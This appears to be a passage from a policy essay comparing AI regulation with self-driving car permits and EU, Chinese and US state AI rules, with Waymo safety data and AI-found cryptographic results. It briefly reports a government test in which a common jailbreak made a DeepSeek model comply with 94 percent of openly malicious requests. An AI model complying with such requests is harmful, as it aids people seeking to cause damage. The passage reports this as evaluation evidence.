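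Security researchers have long reported software flaws privately so that the maker can publish a repair before criminals learn of the flaw. Replacing an encryption method takes much longer, because millions of organisations have to update their systems, and somebody who has stored encrypted messages can still read them later. Even a few months' head start is therefore valuable, but secrecy leaves most organisations unaware of whether they are affected. Bitcoin's price fell sharply after the news, although the *Financial Times* reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, an encryption standard common in online finance.

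Two companies reached such results independently, so a third may soon do the same. Leo Szilard faced this problem when he tried to keep fission research secret in the late 1930s. Secrecy can work for a while if only a few laboratories are close to the discovery and all of them agree to it, but it cannot stop one that refuses. A few days earlier, Anthropic had published its model's results on another kind of encryption, including a new attack that, in the judgment of a panel of cryptographers, does not break current American standards. The companies are deciding case by case what is too dangerous to publish, and no law governs how they decide.

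### Self-driving cars

California has required Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent, to get prior approval in stages. One state agency issues separate permits for testing with a human driver, testing without one, and offering the service to the public. A second agency decides whether the company may charge passengers.

| Stage in California | Year Waymo reached it |
|---|---|
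| Permit to test with a human at the wheel | 2014 |
| Permit to test with nobody in the car | 2018 |
| Paid driverless rides at all hours across San Francisco | 2023 |
| Freeway rides for the public | 2025 |

Waymo's safety record so far is very good. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) reports that over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, the company's cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The figure comes from Waymo's own analysis and depends on how well the comparison accounts for roads and weather, but the method is unlikely to explain all of such a large gap.

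Waymo's record is much weaker evidence about deaths. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles that Americans drive, so human drivers would be expected to have only about three deaths over the distance Waymo's cars have driven. Even if Waymo's cars had never been in a fatal crash, one could be 95 percent confident only that their death rate was no higher than about 1.1 per 100 million miles, which is close to the national average.

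In November 2026 several Waymo cars drove into a freeway construction closure, and one tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt. On 11 November California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, and the company then stopped freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one for a problem it couldn't yet fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. It continued to provide more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

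Driverless cars come close to meeting the requirements of learning by doing. They record what happened, their owners are known, and one software update can repair the whole fleet. But because they run identical software, several cars made the same mistake at the same road closure. The regulator could withdraw permission for one kind of road and leave the rest of the service alone. By contrast, the Commerce Department's order led Anthropic to switch off an entire model over one jailbreak.

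How much the permits contributed is less clear. Waymo opened its first driverless service to the public in 2020 in Arizona, which required much less of companies, and Waymo was careful there too. Uber offers a better comparison. In December 2016 it began carrying passengers in self-driving cars in San Francisco without a testing permit. California revoked the cars' registrations, and Uber moved them to Arizona. In March 2018 one of its test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe. Federal investigators listed Arizona's insufficient oversight among the contributing factors.

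California's permits did not prevent every serious accident either. In October 2023 a car from Waymo's rival Cruise, which had all the necessary permits, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet. The state suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later and accused the company of withholding video of the crash. Cruise later admitted giving federal regulators a false report, and its owner, General Motors, closed the robotaxi business. The permits mattered because they allowed officials to stop the company quickly without first proving negligence in court.

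AI developers can copy some of this. Anthropic's release of Mythos to selected organisations before the public is similar to limiting driverless cars to certain roads. But city traffic changes little from year to year, while a more capable AI model is used for harder tasks and faces cleverer adversaries. It is also impossible to suspend a model once its weights are public.

### European, Chinese and state rules

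The European Union and China both regulate general-purpose AI, in quite different ways.

| | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|
| Main target | The most capable models | Chatbots and similar services open to the public |
| Before release | Notify the European Commission and assess the risks; no approval needed | Pass a security assessment and register with the authorities |
| Main concern | Large-scale accidents and misuse, as well as individual rights | Political content and social stability, as well as fraud and privacy |
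| After release | Report serious incidents and keep the model secure | Remove illegal content and label AI-generated material |
| Strongest penalty | Fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue, or withdrawal of the model | Suspension of the service |

The European duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines for breaking them until August 2026. The four months since then are too short to tell whether anyone is safer, but the duties have affected what companies write down. OpenAI uses one document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, for both the AI Act and California's law on frontier AI. Most large developers also signed the Commission's voluntary code of practice, which explains how to comply with the duties. Meta refused, and Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter.

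AEI blames Europe's technology rules for delayed products and lost investment. Some of the delays are real, but laws other than the AI Act caused the best-known ones. Meta held back its AI assistant from the EU until March 2025 after Ireland's data protection regulator objected to the company's plan to train models on people's posts. The AI Act's rules for high-risk uses can't have delayed much yet, because the EU keeps postponing them.

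According to Ramzanali and Lenhart, California and New York now require the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Illinois will soon require them to hire independent auditors. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a national self-regulator modelled on FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Ramzanali and Lenhart reply that FINRA works only because it enforces laws passed by Congress and is supervised by a government agency, and that an AI version would have neither the laws nor the supervision.

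China comes closest to drug-style approval, and it even has defined endpoints. Under a 2024 technical standard, a chatbot must refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it should not answer and no more than 5 percent of a set it should answer. The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, calls China's approval power a veto over what citizens may use and what AI may tell them, and warns that American vetting could drift the same way. That is a fair description of the Chinese system for services offered to the public, but the authorities had registered 346 such services by the end of March 2025, so the veto hasn't stopped companies from launching chatbots.

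Chinese regulators also loosened their rules before adopting them. Their draft of April 2023 would have required everything a model generated to be true and accurate, which no developer could have guaranteed. The final version, three months later, required only effective measures to improve accuracy and exempted models that companies don't offer to the public. Chinese models have since come close to the best American ones. The approval requirement evidently didn't prevent this, though they might have come closer without it. American limits on chip exports also held them back.

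Some evidence suggests that approval for political content does little for other kinds of safety. In September 2025 the American government's AI testing centre, CAISI, used a common jailbreak on a model from DeepSeek, whose chatbot is available to the Chinese public. The model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models in the test. CAISI is hardly neutral, and it ran the downloadable model without any filters that the Chinese service may add. But anyone can download the model and run it without those filters, and China's registration rules don't apply to them.
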